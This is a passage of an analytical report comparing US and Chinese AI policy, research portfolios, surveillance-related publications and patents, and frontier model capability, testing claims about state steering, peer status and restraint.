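# US–China AI Competition and State Power: How Military and Surveillance Priorities Shape Research, Deployment and Restraint

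## How each state directs AI, and what is in dispute

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments want different things from it. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest American systems. China's main developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are companies too, but they work under a Communist Party government that publishes national plans for AI and has far more power over business than the US government does. Both governments use AI in their armed forces, police and border agencies, and both treat leadership in it as a matter of national security.

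Politicians usually speak of a race. When DeepSeek, then a little-known startup, released a strong model in January 2025, the leader of the Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), who recount the episode in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, object that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. By the autumn of 2026 the two presidents had put AI on the agenda of their own meetings. Much of the argument around those meetings rests on three claims:

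- The steering claim: the priorities of each state shape what its researchers and companies build.
- The peer claim: China is a peer of the United States in AI, and not a runaway leader.
- The restraint claim: an authoritarian state's priorities bring different safety risks, and less restraint in putting AI to use.

The claim that states steer AI concerns each country's research portfolio, meaning how it divides its AI work among fields and uses such as computer vision, language models, military command and policing. Portfolios can differ for many reasons, so a difference alone is weak evidence of steering. The evidence would be stronger if a country's portfolio changed after the state changed what it funded, and changed most among the firms and universities that depend on the state. It would count against the claim if companies built the same products in both countries regardless of state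 plans, or if those plans only recorded what companies were already doing.

Analysts usually test the claim that China is a peer of the United States in AI by comparing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The capability lag is the number of months between one country's best model reaching a given level and the other's reaching it. China would be a peer if it lagged by only months overall and led in some fields. The claim would be false if China lagged by years or led nearly everywhere.

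The claim that authoritarian rule weakens restraint on AI is the hardest to test. In an authoritarian state, such as China under the Communist Party, voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and no independent court, press or party can bind those rulers. Restraint is a decision or rule that keeps a usable AI system from being built, released or used in some way, so an army that has no working autonomous drone shows no restraint by not flying one. Evidence for the claim would be Chinese agencies fielding systems that American agencies could also have but forgo, or hazards in Chinese models that trace back to what the state asked of their developers. Evidence against it would be American agencies fielding the same systems, Chinese officials holding back things that Americans release, or safety gaps that come from a shortage of money and staff rather than from the regime.

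### The tools of state direction

The most straightforward way for a state to direct AI is to spend money on it. Agencies fund research that no company would pay for, and the grants attract laboratories and students. Procurement influences a later stage, when firms build a product because the state has offered to buy it. Chinese military units, for instance, publish requests for proposals (RFPs), which describe what they want and invite bids. A buyer can also attach conditions to a contract, and a company that wants the contract may change the product it sells to everyone else.

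Regulation can enable the use of AI as well as restrict it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes two Chinese methods in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's newest five-year plan. Under "trigger-based" regulation, officials let a technology spread and step in when concrete harm appears. In a "sandbox", they first create the special permissions the technology needs to leave the laboratory. Driverless taxis needed a sandbox. Zhang counts them in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones, although the American company Waymo began its trials years earlier.

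States also hold data that nobody else has, such as medical records, satellite images and police camera footage, and a firm with access can train systems its rivals cannot. Both governments can compel cooperation by law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The two countries differ greatly in how far courts and legislatures can limit such powers.

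Unlike the other tools, export controls steer the other country's researchers. The United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In his testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) judges that the controls slowed Chinese developers in the near term and pushed them toward methods that need less computing power. The controls also led Chinese policymakers to prioritize building a domestic chip industry. Some of China's strategy therefore began as a response to American policy.

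### China's plans and buyers

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists three goals: to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan covers economic growth, public services, defense and social control together. Under it, AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. However, one of the plan's basic principles is "market-dominant" development, with companies choosing the technical route.

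The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's national police, is the natural customer for crowd-surveillance software. The ministry and the provincial, city and county bureaus beneath it buy cameras, face recognition and programs that link databases. Vendors therefore deal with many police customers, each with its own budget.

China's military buyer of AI is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. The PLA calls the current stage of its modernization "intelligentization", which means building AI into command, sensing and weapons. It seeks products such as AI decision support systems, which gather and fuse data, then identify targets, forecast events or propose actions to a human who decides. Civilian firms and universities have much of the expertise needed for these systems, and the policy of military-civil fusion is meant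 to draw them into supplying the armed forces. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) calls it a whole-of-society approach. According to War on the Rocks, Xi Jinping had already made it a national strategy by January 2017, when he set up a commission, which he chaired, to guide it.

According to Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, officials shelved the name by the end of the 2010s amid foreign criticism, and a successor called national strategic integration became prominent after March 2023. Cheung considers the successor larger and more ambitious. Searching Chinese documents for the old term alone will miss part of the policy. Also in 2023, the leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission under Party oversight. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, interprets this as tighter authoritarian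 control of research.

In August 2025 the State Council published a program for civilian AI use, the "AI Plus" opinions, translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The opinions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. They set a target for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. None of the six fields is military, but the governance part includes early warning for the police and the use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". A companion document, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

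The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, combines these policies for the years to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the 2021 plan. Its tools include state purchases of computing services, more procurement of Chinese-made innovations, and a national ledger of data resources, according to EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. In the defense chapters, the planners promise "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and a better channel for bringing civilian technology into the military. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes in the DigiChina forum that the plan reflects a worry that a far larger share of China's breakthroughs than of America's happens in state universities and institutes, and that companies often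 fail to adopt them. The planners intend to address this by giving companies more money and influence.

China's five-year plans show what its leaders want, but they are poor evidence of what those leaders achieve. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, compared the defense chapters of successive plans and found that much of the language on military-civil fusion was repeated. The PLA's newspaper warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still adjusting the certificates a civilian firm needs before it can take part. In the newest plan, leaders promise "green channels" to speed up the process for such firms. Tang reads these exceptional measures as a hint that the obstacles persist. Although fusion is total on paper, many civilian firms have stayed outside the defense supply chain.

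### American money and American agencies

The United States has no five-year plan, and private spending on AI far exceeds the state's. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned a combined $650 billion in capital spending for 2026, by Chan's figures. The Pentagon's budget request for AI was about $1.8 billion in 2024, up from roughly $800 million in 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The years differ, and no budget line captures all military software that uses AI. Still, a gap of more than 300 to one makes the Pentagon a small customer for general-purpose models. The proportions look different in China, where Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years and a new national venture capital fund, with robotics among its key targets, is to have $138 billion.

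The American government has more influence where private demand is weak or years away. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the Pentagon, ran contests for driverless vehicles in the mid-2000s, well before there was a market for them. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone footage using computer vision. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt frontier models to its work. Among American buyers, the Department of Homeland Security is the closest counterpart to the Chinese police. Its border agency matches travelers' faces against passport and visa photos, and its immigration agency buys data and analysis software from private vendors.

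In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration set out to speed up AI mainly by removing rules, making data centers easier to build and promoting American systems abroad. Under the plan, federal agencies were also to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of what the administration regards as ideological bias. The administration extended the program in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission, an order to use the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to support AI for research, and in December 2025 with an order for the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

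Chorzempa compared the American and Chinese plans in the DigiChina forum and found "striking similarities". Both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition, want faster development and wider use, and favor open models despite the safety risks. The Americans seek "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the Chinese text is full of military metaphors. He sees the sharpest difference in the role of the state, which in China takes on supplying chips, computing networks and data.

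Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, calls China an engineering state and the United States a lawyerly society in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency. An engineering state can concentrate resources on huge physical projects. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, so its data centers have enough power. A lawyerly society protects inventions and fortunes, and entrepreneurs take risks because they expect to keep the proceeds. Wang used to think the engineering state was better placed in the long run, provided it could solve its chip shortage, but he changed his mind over the past year. The gap in computing power keeps widening, and Beijing has added to it by pressing laboratories to buy domestic chips. The laboratories' leaders also remember what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of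 Alibaba, when it cracked down on technology companies in 2020.

Wang's contrast fits electricity better than software. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a private hedge fund rather than a state program. But his second thoughts matter for the steering claim because they suggest that a state strong enough to direct its companies can also frighten them or leave them with worse tools.

### One race or several

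Many analysts hold that the United States and China are pursuing different goals in AI. In their view, American laboratories are rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to match or outthink people across most tasks, while China's leaders mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Chan, who gives the fullest version of this view, argues that China is competing on model efficiency, adoption, integration with the physical world and self-sufficiency in chips.

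Efficiency means getting more out of fewer chips. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each fragment of text, and on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American companies have documented large distillation campaigns against their own systems. Chan thinks these campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish innovations that American researchers recognize as genuine.

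Adoption depends on open-weight models, whose learned numerical values are published so that anyone can run and alter them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) interprets this as a deliberate bid for influence, in which widespread use of cheap, open and exportable models could make China dominant even if the most powerful model is American. Robotics also has a prominent place in the five-year plan, and the Chinese firm Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

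Official language on AGI partly supports this reading. The government's 2026 work report omits the term, as the writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum, and the five-year plan has a single phrase about exploring paths toward it. That phrase is ambiguous because the Chinese words can mean "general-purpose AI", without the American suggestion of a humanlike mind. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) nonetheless treats the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

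Chinese laboratories pursue general AI too. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to create it, and Chan acknowledges that Alibaba expresses the same ambition. The government is leaving room for this work. In EUCLERA's text, the planners promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which frontier training needs. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy AI widely at the same time. American companies are also active in physical applications of AI. By Chan's own account, Waymo and Tesla lead in driverless technology, and American firms have some of the best robotics models. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including those to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations and to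 bring it into the economy, and they see both countries competing in all of them.

A deeper doubt is whether Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency and open release because the state wants them to. A laboratory short of chips will work on efficiency whatever its government prefers, and one that cannot match American models on quality has good reason to give its own away. Chan names both constraint and policy as causes, but separating them would require seeing what Chinese developers do with plentiful chips, which they have not yet had. Judgments about a country's AI priorities also become outdated quickly. Dohmen (2024), in *Assessing China's AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities*, reported a workshop whose participants saw less interest in China in language models for chatbots than in industrial uses. Four months after the memo came out, American senators were talking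 about Sputnik in response to DeepSeek's model. The "multiple races" thesis holds up as an account of what Chinese officials emphasize, but it is doubtful as an account of what the best Chinese laboratories are trying to build.

### The state, the companies and the country

Much of the confusion comes from the ambiguity of the word "China", and "America" is nearly as ambiguous. "China prioritizes surveillance" may refer to the state (ministries, police, the PLA and the Party), to the companies, which want revenue and sometimes AGI, or to the country, meaning everything that people and organizations in it do. Evidence about one is not evidence about the others. A police tender shows what a police bureau wants, and a count of papers by Chinese universities describes the country. Even the country is hard to define. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers work in American laboratories, drawn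 by pay, colleagues and better access to computing power.

Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing makes following its goals the cheapest option for firms, rather than ordering them to build particular models. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese chips. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public-sector contracts had come to require it in practice. The state's influence is fairly clear in that case but less clear in DeepSeek's open release. Sun regards the release as a sound commercial bet that happens to serve the state, and a firm seeking only profit might have done the same.

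Companies also influence the state. Transformer describes how Palantir and Scale AI, two American suppliers of military software and data, cited the Chinese threat while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won contracts. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. If companies help set the state's priorities, a match between those priorities and the companies' products is weak evidence that the state directed the companies.

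A study by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, reported in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, scored the United States and China yes or no on five conditions: regulation, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. It concluded that government investment and military integration were the decisive factors in AI leadership, but the method cannot support that conclusion. Both countries are leaders, so any condition on which both score yes will look necessary. A yes-or-no score also barely distinguishes a $1.8 billion budget request alongside $650 billion of private spending from a state that finances whole industries. A better test would include a country that spent heavily on military AI and still fell behind, but the study has none.

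## What publications and patents show about research priorities

Publications and patents allow a finer comparison than a yes-or-no score because they record what each country's researchers worked on from year to year. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that more than half the papers Chinese teams published in 2020 were in computer vision (software that interprets images and video) and pattern recognition, the fields most used in surveillance. China's computer vision firms also depended largely on governments for their revenue. These figures support the popular view that police demand for surveillance steers Chinese research, but figures for China alone cannot show that its mix of research is unusual, let alone that the state made it so.

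### How to measure a research portfolio

Analysts need a database of papers and a way to assign each paper a topic and a country. Some assign topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and others train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples. A third method uses citations. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) uses a CSET map that groups 104.8 million papers into about 127,000 clusters. Papers in a cluster tend to cite one another more than papers outside it, so a cluster usually corresponds to a research problem. Analysts normally assign the country by the address of the author's institution, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as an American author.

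A raw count favors whichever country publishes most. The specialization ratio corrects for this:

**specialization ratio = (country's papers on the topic ÷ country's AI papers) ÷ (world's papers on the topic ÷ world's AI papers)**

Dividing a topic's share of a country's AI papers by its share of the world's AI papers shows how much weight the country gives the topic relative to the world. Dividing the country's share of the world's papers on the topic by its share of all AI papers gives the same number. A ratio of 1 means the country gives the topic the same weight as the world does, and a ratio of 2 means it gives the topic twice the weight. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) reports that computer vision made up 39% of China's AI papers and 30% of the world's in 2019, a ratio of 1.3. The world figure includes China,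 so comparing China with all other countries would give a somewhat higher ratio.

The ratio covers one topic at a time, but *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) compares whole portfolios. It calculates the share of each country's papers that fall under each of 64 keywords, adds up the absolute differences between the two countries' shares, and halves the sum. The result is 0 for identical portfolios and 1 for portfolios with nothing in common. If vision and "everything else" were the only two topics, China and the world would be 0.09 apart in 2019, because 9 in every 100 papers would have to change topic to close the gap.

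Ish and colleagues applied this measure to English-language abstracts up to 2018. Around 1990, research in both countries shifted toward neural networks, much more heavily in China. In the 2000s, China's topics resembled American topics of the 1990s, and after 2010 the gap closed. By 2018, the two countries' research was "different in emphasis rather than wholly different". The researchers think the two communities influence each other, which is plausible because papers and people cross borders easily.

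The United States and China have different aims but ended up with similar research, which is some evidence against the claim that state priorities steer research. However, Ish and colleagues took their keywords from a popular American-style software library and the programs of three international conferences, so they could have missed a topic that mattered mainly to Chinese police bureaus.

### Computer vision and surveillance up to 2019

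Differences are easier to see among the most influential papers. CSET compared the two countries' highly cited AI papers from 2010 to 2019, along with papers at 13 top conferences. China had a disproportionate share of the leading papers in clusters on general-purpose computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses. The United States had a disproportionate share in clusters on ethics, safety and new algorithms for deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

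Over the same decade, China's output of top-5% papers rose from half of America's to parity. Much of China's strength among the most-cited 1% of papers was in computer vision. Without computer vision papers, the United States led that group, according to CSET's *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision*.

These findings are dated. The data end three years before ChatGPT's release, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have since made language models central to Chinese AI.

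The comparison also treats computer vision as a single field, although most of it has no particular connection with the police. Acharya and colleagues therefore trained a program to pick out the task that each vision paper dealt with, and they selected six tasks that serve to watch people:

- recognizing faces
- following one person from camera to camera, known as person re-identification
- recognizing actions
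- recognizing emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

About 14,000 (5.5%) of the roughly 260,000 vision papers published worldwide from 2015 to 2019 involved one of these tasks. In 2019 the share was 6% in China, 4% in the United States and the European Union, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Chinese vision researchers therefore gave surveillance more weight than Americans did, but less than researchers in India, a democracy. Vision made up 39% of Chinese AI papers and 30% of the world's, so surveillance accounted for about 2.3% of Chinese AI papers and 1.7% of the world's, a ratio of about 1.4. Chinese researchers wrote around 40% of the world's visual surveillance papers mainly because they wrote so many papers on vision.

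The popular view that Chinese research favors surveillance has more support in narrower tasks. Papers on person re-identification rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, and Chinese researchers wrote 56% of them over that period, compared with just over a third of all computer vision papers. They also wrote nearly half of the 2019 papers on crowds and on fooling face recognition. All three kinds of research have obvious uses for police forces with thousands of cameras, but also for retail chains.

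The State Council issued its AI plan in July 2017, in the middle of this period, so these figures also allow a rough test of whether the plan steered research. Surveillance tasks made up 6% of Chinese vision research in both 2015 and 2019, and vision's share of Chinese AI research also stayed constant. If the plan redirected researchers toward social control, the change was too small or too slow to show within two years in English-language papers. Chinese police had been buying cameras before 2017, so their demand may have shaped research earlier. Studies of police contracts and the firms that won them are better suited to detecting that influence.

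American and Chinese institutions also publish together. Of 1,894 visual surveillance papers with an American institution, 525 (28%) also had a Chinese one. CSET found that US–Chinese teams produced 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019. Giving each country full credit for a joint paper makes the same work look like evidence of two national priorities.

### Papers by China's police and armed forces

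The state is most likely to steer the research of its own employees. Murdick and colleagues collected AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author from the Ministry of Public Security, the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force that keeps internal order) or the PLA. They found more than 55,000, and 93% of these appeared only in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language research. PLA authors contributed to 94% of the collected papers that were in CNKI.

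From 2017 to 2019, the number of AI papers from these forces grew by 18% a year, while their total output on all subjects fell by about 3% a year. The growth in AI papers may be a response to the leadership's new interest in AI, though it was only a little faster than the growth in Chinese AI research as a whole, which was about 14% a year by Acharya and colleagues' count.

Murdick and colleagues then sorted 13,093 of the papers, those in clusters strongly associated with AI, into four fields. Their counts can be used to calculate specialization ratios, with the three forces combined as the baseline instead of the world. Computer vision accounted for 58% of the Ministry of Public Security's papers (470 of 811) and 42% of the three forces' combined papers (5,503 of 13,093), so the ministry's ratio for vision is 1.38.

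| Force | Papers | Computer vision | Language processing | Robotics | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 811 | 1.38 | 1.98 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| People's Armed Police | 357 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| PLA | 11,925 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The PLA wrote 91% of the papers, so its ratios were unlikely to be far from 1. The police ratios are more informative. The ministry leans toward vision, as expected, but it leans even more toward language processing, which in these papers often means analyzing social media or judging the sentiment of a text. That figure is based on only 47 papers, so it is weak evidence.

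Each PLA service writes about its own problems. The navy's ratio for robotics is 1.55, and its authors work on underwater vehicles and radar. Rocket Force authors study how a missile can recognize its target or find its position from the stars. Air force authors wrote 106 papers in one cluster that deals largely with target recognition. They wrote 56 of them with researchers from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with long-standing military ties, and nearly all of the 56 involved one member, Northwestern Polytechnical University. In that cluster at least, the air force's outside help came from old defense partners, although the military-civil fusion policy was supposed to reach well beyond them.

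Some of the research is close to becoming a product. In 2017, a ministry research center that had sponsored two papers on visual tracking unveiled a system for airports in Nanjing and Chengdu. The system was designed to combine camera footage with passengers' social media profiles so officers could identify suspicious travelers or watch a crowd form.

The study shows that Chinese security researchers work on security problems, as their counterparts in almost any country would. Murdick and colleagues did not count papers from the Pentagon's laboratories or American police agencies, so their figures cannot show whether the Chinese forces are unusual. They also left out university research that the forces funded but did not co-author. That omission matters for the claim that the state steers research, because grants are one of the main ways a state could redirect people who do not work for it.

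### Newer counts of papers and patents

CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* updated the comparison of highly cited papers to 2021. Using the top 10% instead of the top 5%, it found that China had already overtaken the United States in 2016. Yet for 2018 to 2022 it found the United States ahead in machine learning and natural language processing, two of the most important subfields.

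The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had studied the same subfields and years but found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language processing. It used a different database, found papers by keyword, ranked citations within a different set of papers and split the credit for joint work. Neither count is obviously wrong. A lead that disappears when the database and counting method change is too small to support much of an argument about state priorities.

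By 2024 China was the leading producer of research in more than half of AI's prominent fields, according to CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024). Some of the worldwide figures behind that finding appear on the news site OODA Loop. Computer vision made up about 32% of AI research and grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, while language processing made up 11% and grew by 104%. Vision research was therefore growing quickly worldwide, and heavy investment in it was not unique to China.

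The most recent broad figures are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
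| Share of citations to AI patents granted 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |

Both countries' publication shares look low because 39% of the papers had no recorded country. If those papers are distributed among countries like the rest, China produced about 29% of all the papers and the United States 12%. China has a large lead in number of papers and a smaller one in citations. It does not lead among the 100 most-cited papers, but since 2021 the American total in that group has fallen from 64 and the Chinese total has risen from 33. On this evidence, China is at least a peer of the United States in published research.

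The gap between volume and influence is wider for patents. China granted about 98,000 AI patents in 2024 and the United States about 16,000, but American patents receive over half of all citations from later patents. This is partly because the citation figure covers 15 years, and the United States still had 42.8% of new AI patents in 2015. Older patents have also had longer to collect citations. By a fairer measure, which follows patents over time from publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited, compared with 19% of American ones.

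Stanford HAI also compared what the patents cover and found that the same broad classes, for core computing and data processing, dominate in both countries. This doesn't suggest that the two states are steering inventors in opposite directions, although classes this broad could easily hide an emphasis on policing.

The two countries differ more clearly in who does the research. Industry produces about a quarter of American AI publications, compared with 18% of China's. Government institutions produce a quarter of China's, so the Chinese state employs many of the researchers whose priorities it might want to change.

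### Responsible-AI papers and the reversal of 2025

Research on safety bears on the restraint claim, because if an authoritarian state had little use for safety, its scientists might be expected to neglect the subject. Recent figures from Stanford HAI do not fit that expectation, though CSET's figures for the 2010s do. Stanford HAI counted papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences, using keywords for privacy, fairness, explainability, and security and safety. In 2024 the United States had 788 such papers and China 322. In 2025 China had 812 and the United States 394. China was involved in a quarter of the papers in 2024 and more than half in 2025.

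A swing of that size in twelve months is suspicious. Stanford HAI considers it consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally, but China already had that lead in 2024, when it was far behind on responsible AI. The American count fell by exactly half while the worldwide total rose by 19%, and researchers seldom abandon a subject so quickly. A change in how the database recorded authors' countries might explain part of the drop, and it would be sensible to wait for another year's figures before naming a new leader. The United States still has the larger total from 2019 to 2025.

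The raw counts also don't account for how many papers each country published overall at these conferences. If Chinese authors contributed to half of all the papers in 2025, 812 is about what one would expect from a country with no special interest in responsible AI. A specialization ratio would adjust for overall output, but it requires each country's total at the same six conferences.

Even allowing for a large error, several hundred papers a year are strong evidence that Chinese researchers study AI safety and that the state lets them. They are much weaker evidence about whether Chinese companies test their models before release, because a conference paper on safety doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

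### From vision papers to surveillance patents

Surveillance research looks less like a Chinese specialty when one follows papers to the inventions that came out of them. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced links from computer vision papers to later patents. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they examined more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents.

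Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, reports a fivefold increase in papers linked to surveillance patents. Nature Asia (2025) dates the increase from the 1990s to the 2010s and adds that the United States and China produced far more of these papers than all other countries. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. The researchers also found that authors often obscured this by calling people "objects".

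Kalluri and colleagues found that 90% of sampled vision papers concern data about people, while Acharya and colleagues found surveillance in 6%, because the two teams used different definitions. Acharya and colleagues counted only papers that dealt with one of six tasks. Kalluri and colleagues included any extraction of human data, such as detecting body parts, people out shopping, or the homes, streets and offices where people spend their time. Their definition covers software that helps a driverless car avoid pedestrians, even though its designers may not care who the pedestrians are. The narrow definition leaves out general methods that the police later adopt, and the broad one includes much work that no police force will ever use.

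In the most-cited 2019 paper on person re-identification, researchers from several Chinese institutes trained a network to follow shoppers across six cameras in a supermarket. They credited most of the field's recent progress to general techniques for training neural networks rather than to anything specific to tracking people. The United States was over-represented in that kind of algorithmic work. American laboratories can therefore contribute a good deal to surveillance without publishing many papers about it, and Chinese laboratories can do the same for American vendors.

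The patent evidence also has weaknesses. Computer vision grew enormously over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the count is not proof that the field turned toward surveillance. The two countries that publish most would also be expected to lead in almost any category. Nor does a patent show that a technology was used for surveillance, since its owner may be a phone maker or may never sell anything. Still, the study undermines the use of vision research as a marker of authoritarian priorities, because American institutions produced so much of the same kind of research.

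Murdick and colleagues found that 12% of the security forces' AI papers had co-authors from hospitals or other medical organizations. Counting every PLA paper on image analysis as a weapons project would misclassify some medical research.

### Chinese-language, secret and company research

Many of these counts rest on English-language papers, but Chinese researchers publish much of their work in Chinese. When Ish and colleagues searched for "machine learning", they found 4,365 papers from China in an English-language database and 10,733 in the Chinese database CNKI under the Chinese term. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that the center added CNKI to its own collection for this reason. Acharya and colleagues could use only the English papers, because they had trained their program on English text. English counts miss the most work from the authors closest to the state, since nearly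 all of the security forces' AI papers are in Chinese. China therefore probably produces more surveillance research than the English counts suggest, though surveillance's share of Chinese AI research could be higher or lower.

Secrecy limits the public research record in both countries. Murdick and colleagues found fewer than 50 public papers from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and left it out of their analysis. They also suspect that the People's Armed Police publishes a smaller fraction of its work than the regular police do. American intelligence agencies have the same reasons not to publish. An agency with few public papers on a subject may have no interest in it or may consider it too important to discuss openly.

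Unpublished company research is the largest gap in publication data for anyone comparing frontier models. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's figures, but its contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. Chinese laboratories still publish many of their methods, partly because they release models openly. Publication counts therefore probably understate American work on frontier models more than they understate Chinese work.

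## What capability tests and computing power show about China as a peer

Anyone with access to a model can test it, even if its developer publishes nothing about how it works. Capability tests therefore cover the American frontier models that publication counts tend to miss. They also let researchers check the forecast, common a few years ago, that China would pull well ahead of the United States.

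### The forecasts of a Chinese lead

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made the best-known case for China as a peer in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He argued that researchers had already made the big discoveries in deep learning, so the advantage would pass to whoever applied them fastest. He believed China had more data from phones and mobile payments, tougher entrepreneurs, plenty of good engineers and a helpful government. Lee expected that within five years China would lead clearly in perception (recognizing faces and speech) and slightly in internet services, draw level in autonomous machines, and still trail in business software.

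Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI used citation counts instead. In March 2019 they predicted that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 10% of papers in 2020 and in the most-cited 1% by 2025. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that China could become the world's AI leader within a decade if trends continued.

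Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, went furthest, telling the Financial Times in October 2021 that China's victory was "already a done deal". He blamed Pentagon bureaucracy, American debates about ethics and Google's reluctance to do military work, whereas Chinese companies, he said, had to cooperate with their government. He was judging how well the Pentagon buys software and offered no measurements of any AI models.

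Cady and Etzioni came fairly close, since Chinese researchers now have nearly as many of the 100 most-cited papers as Americans do. Lee was mostly right about perception but wrong that the age of discovery had ended. Language models soon became the center of the field, and developers trained them mainly on public text with huge numbers of advanced chips, so China's wealth of payment data helped little. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. The commission's decade runs until 2031, so its warning could still come true, but the runaway Chinese lead that Chaillan described has not appeared.

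### What a 2.7% gap means

The most widely reported figure for the gap between the top US and Chinese AI models is 2.7%. Stanford HAI calculated it from ratings on Arena, a website where people submit a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top rating, 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

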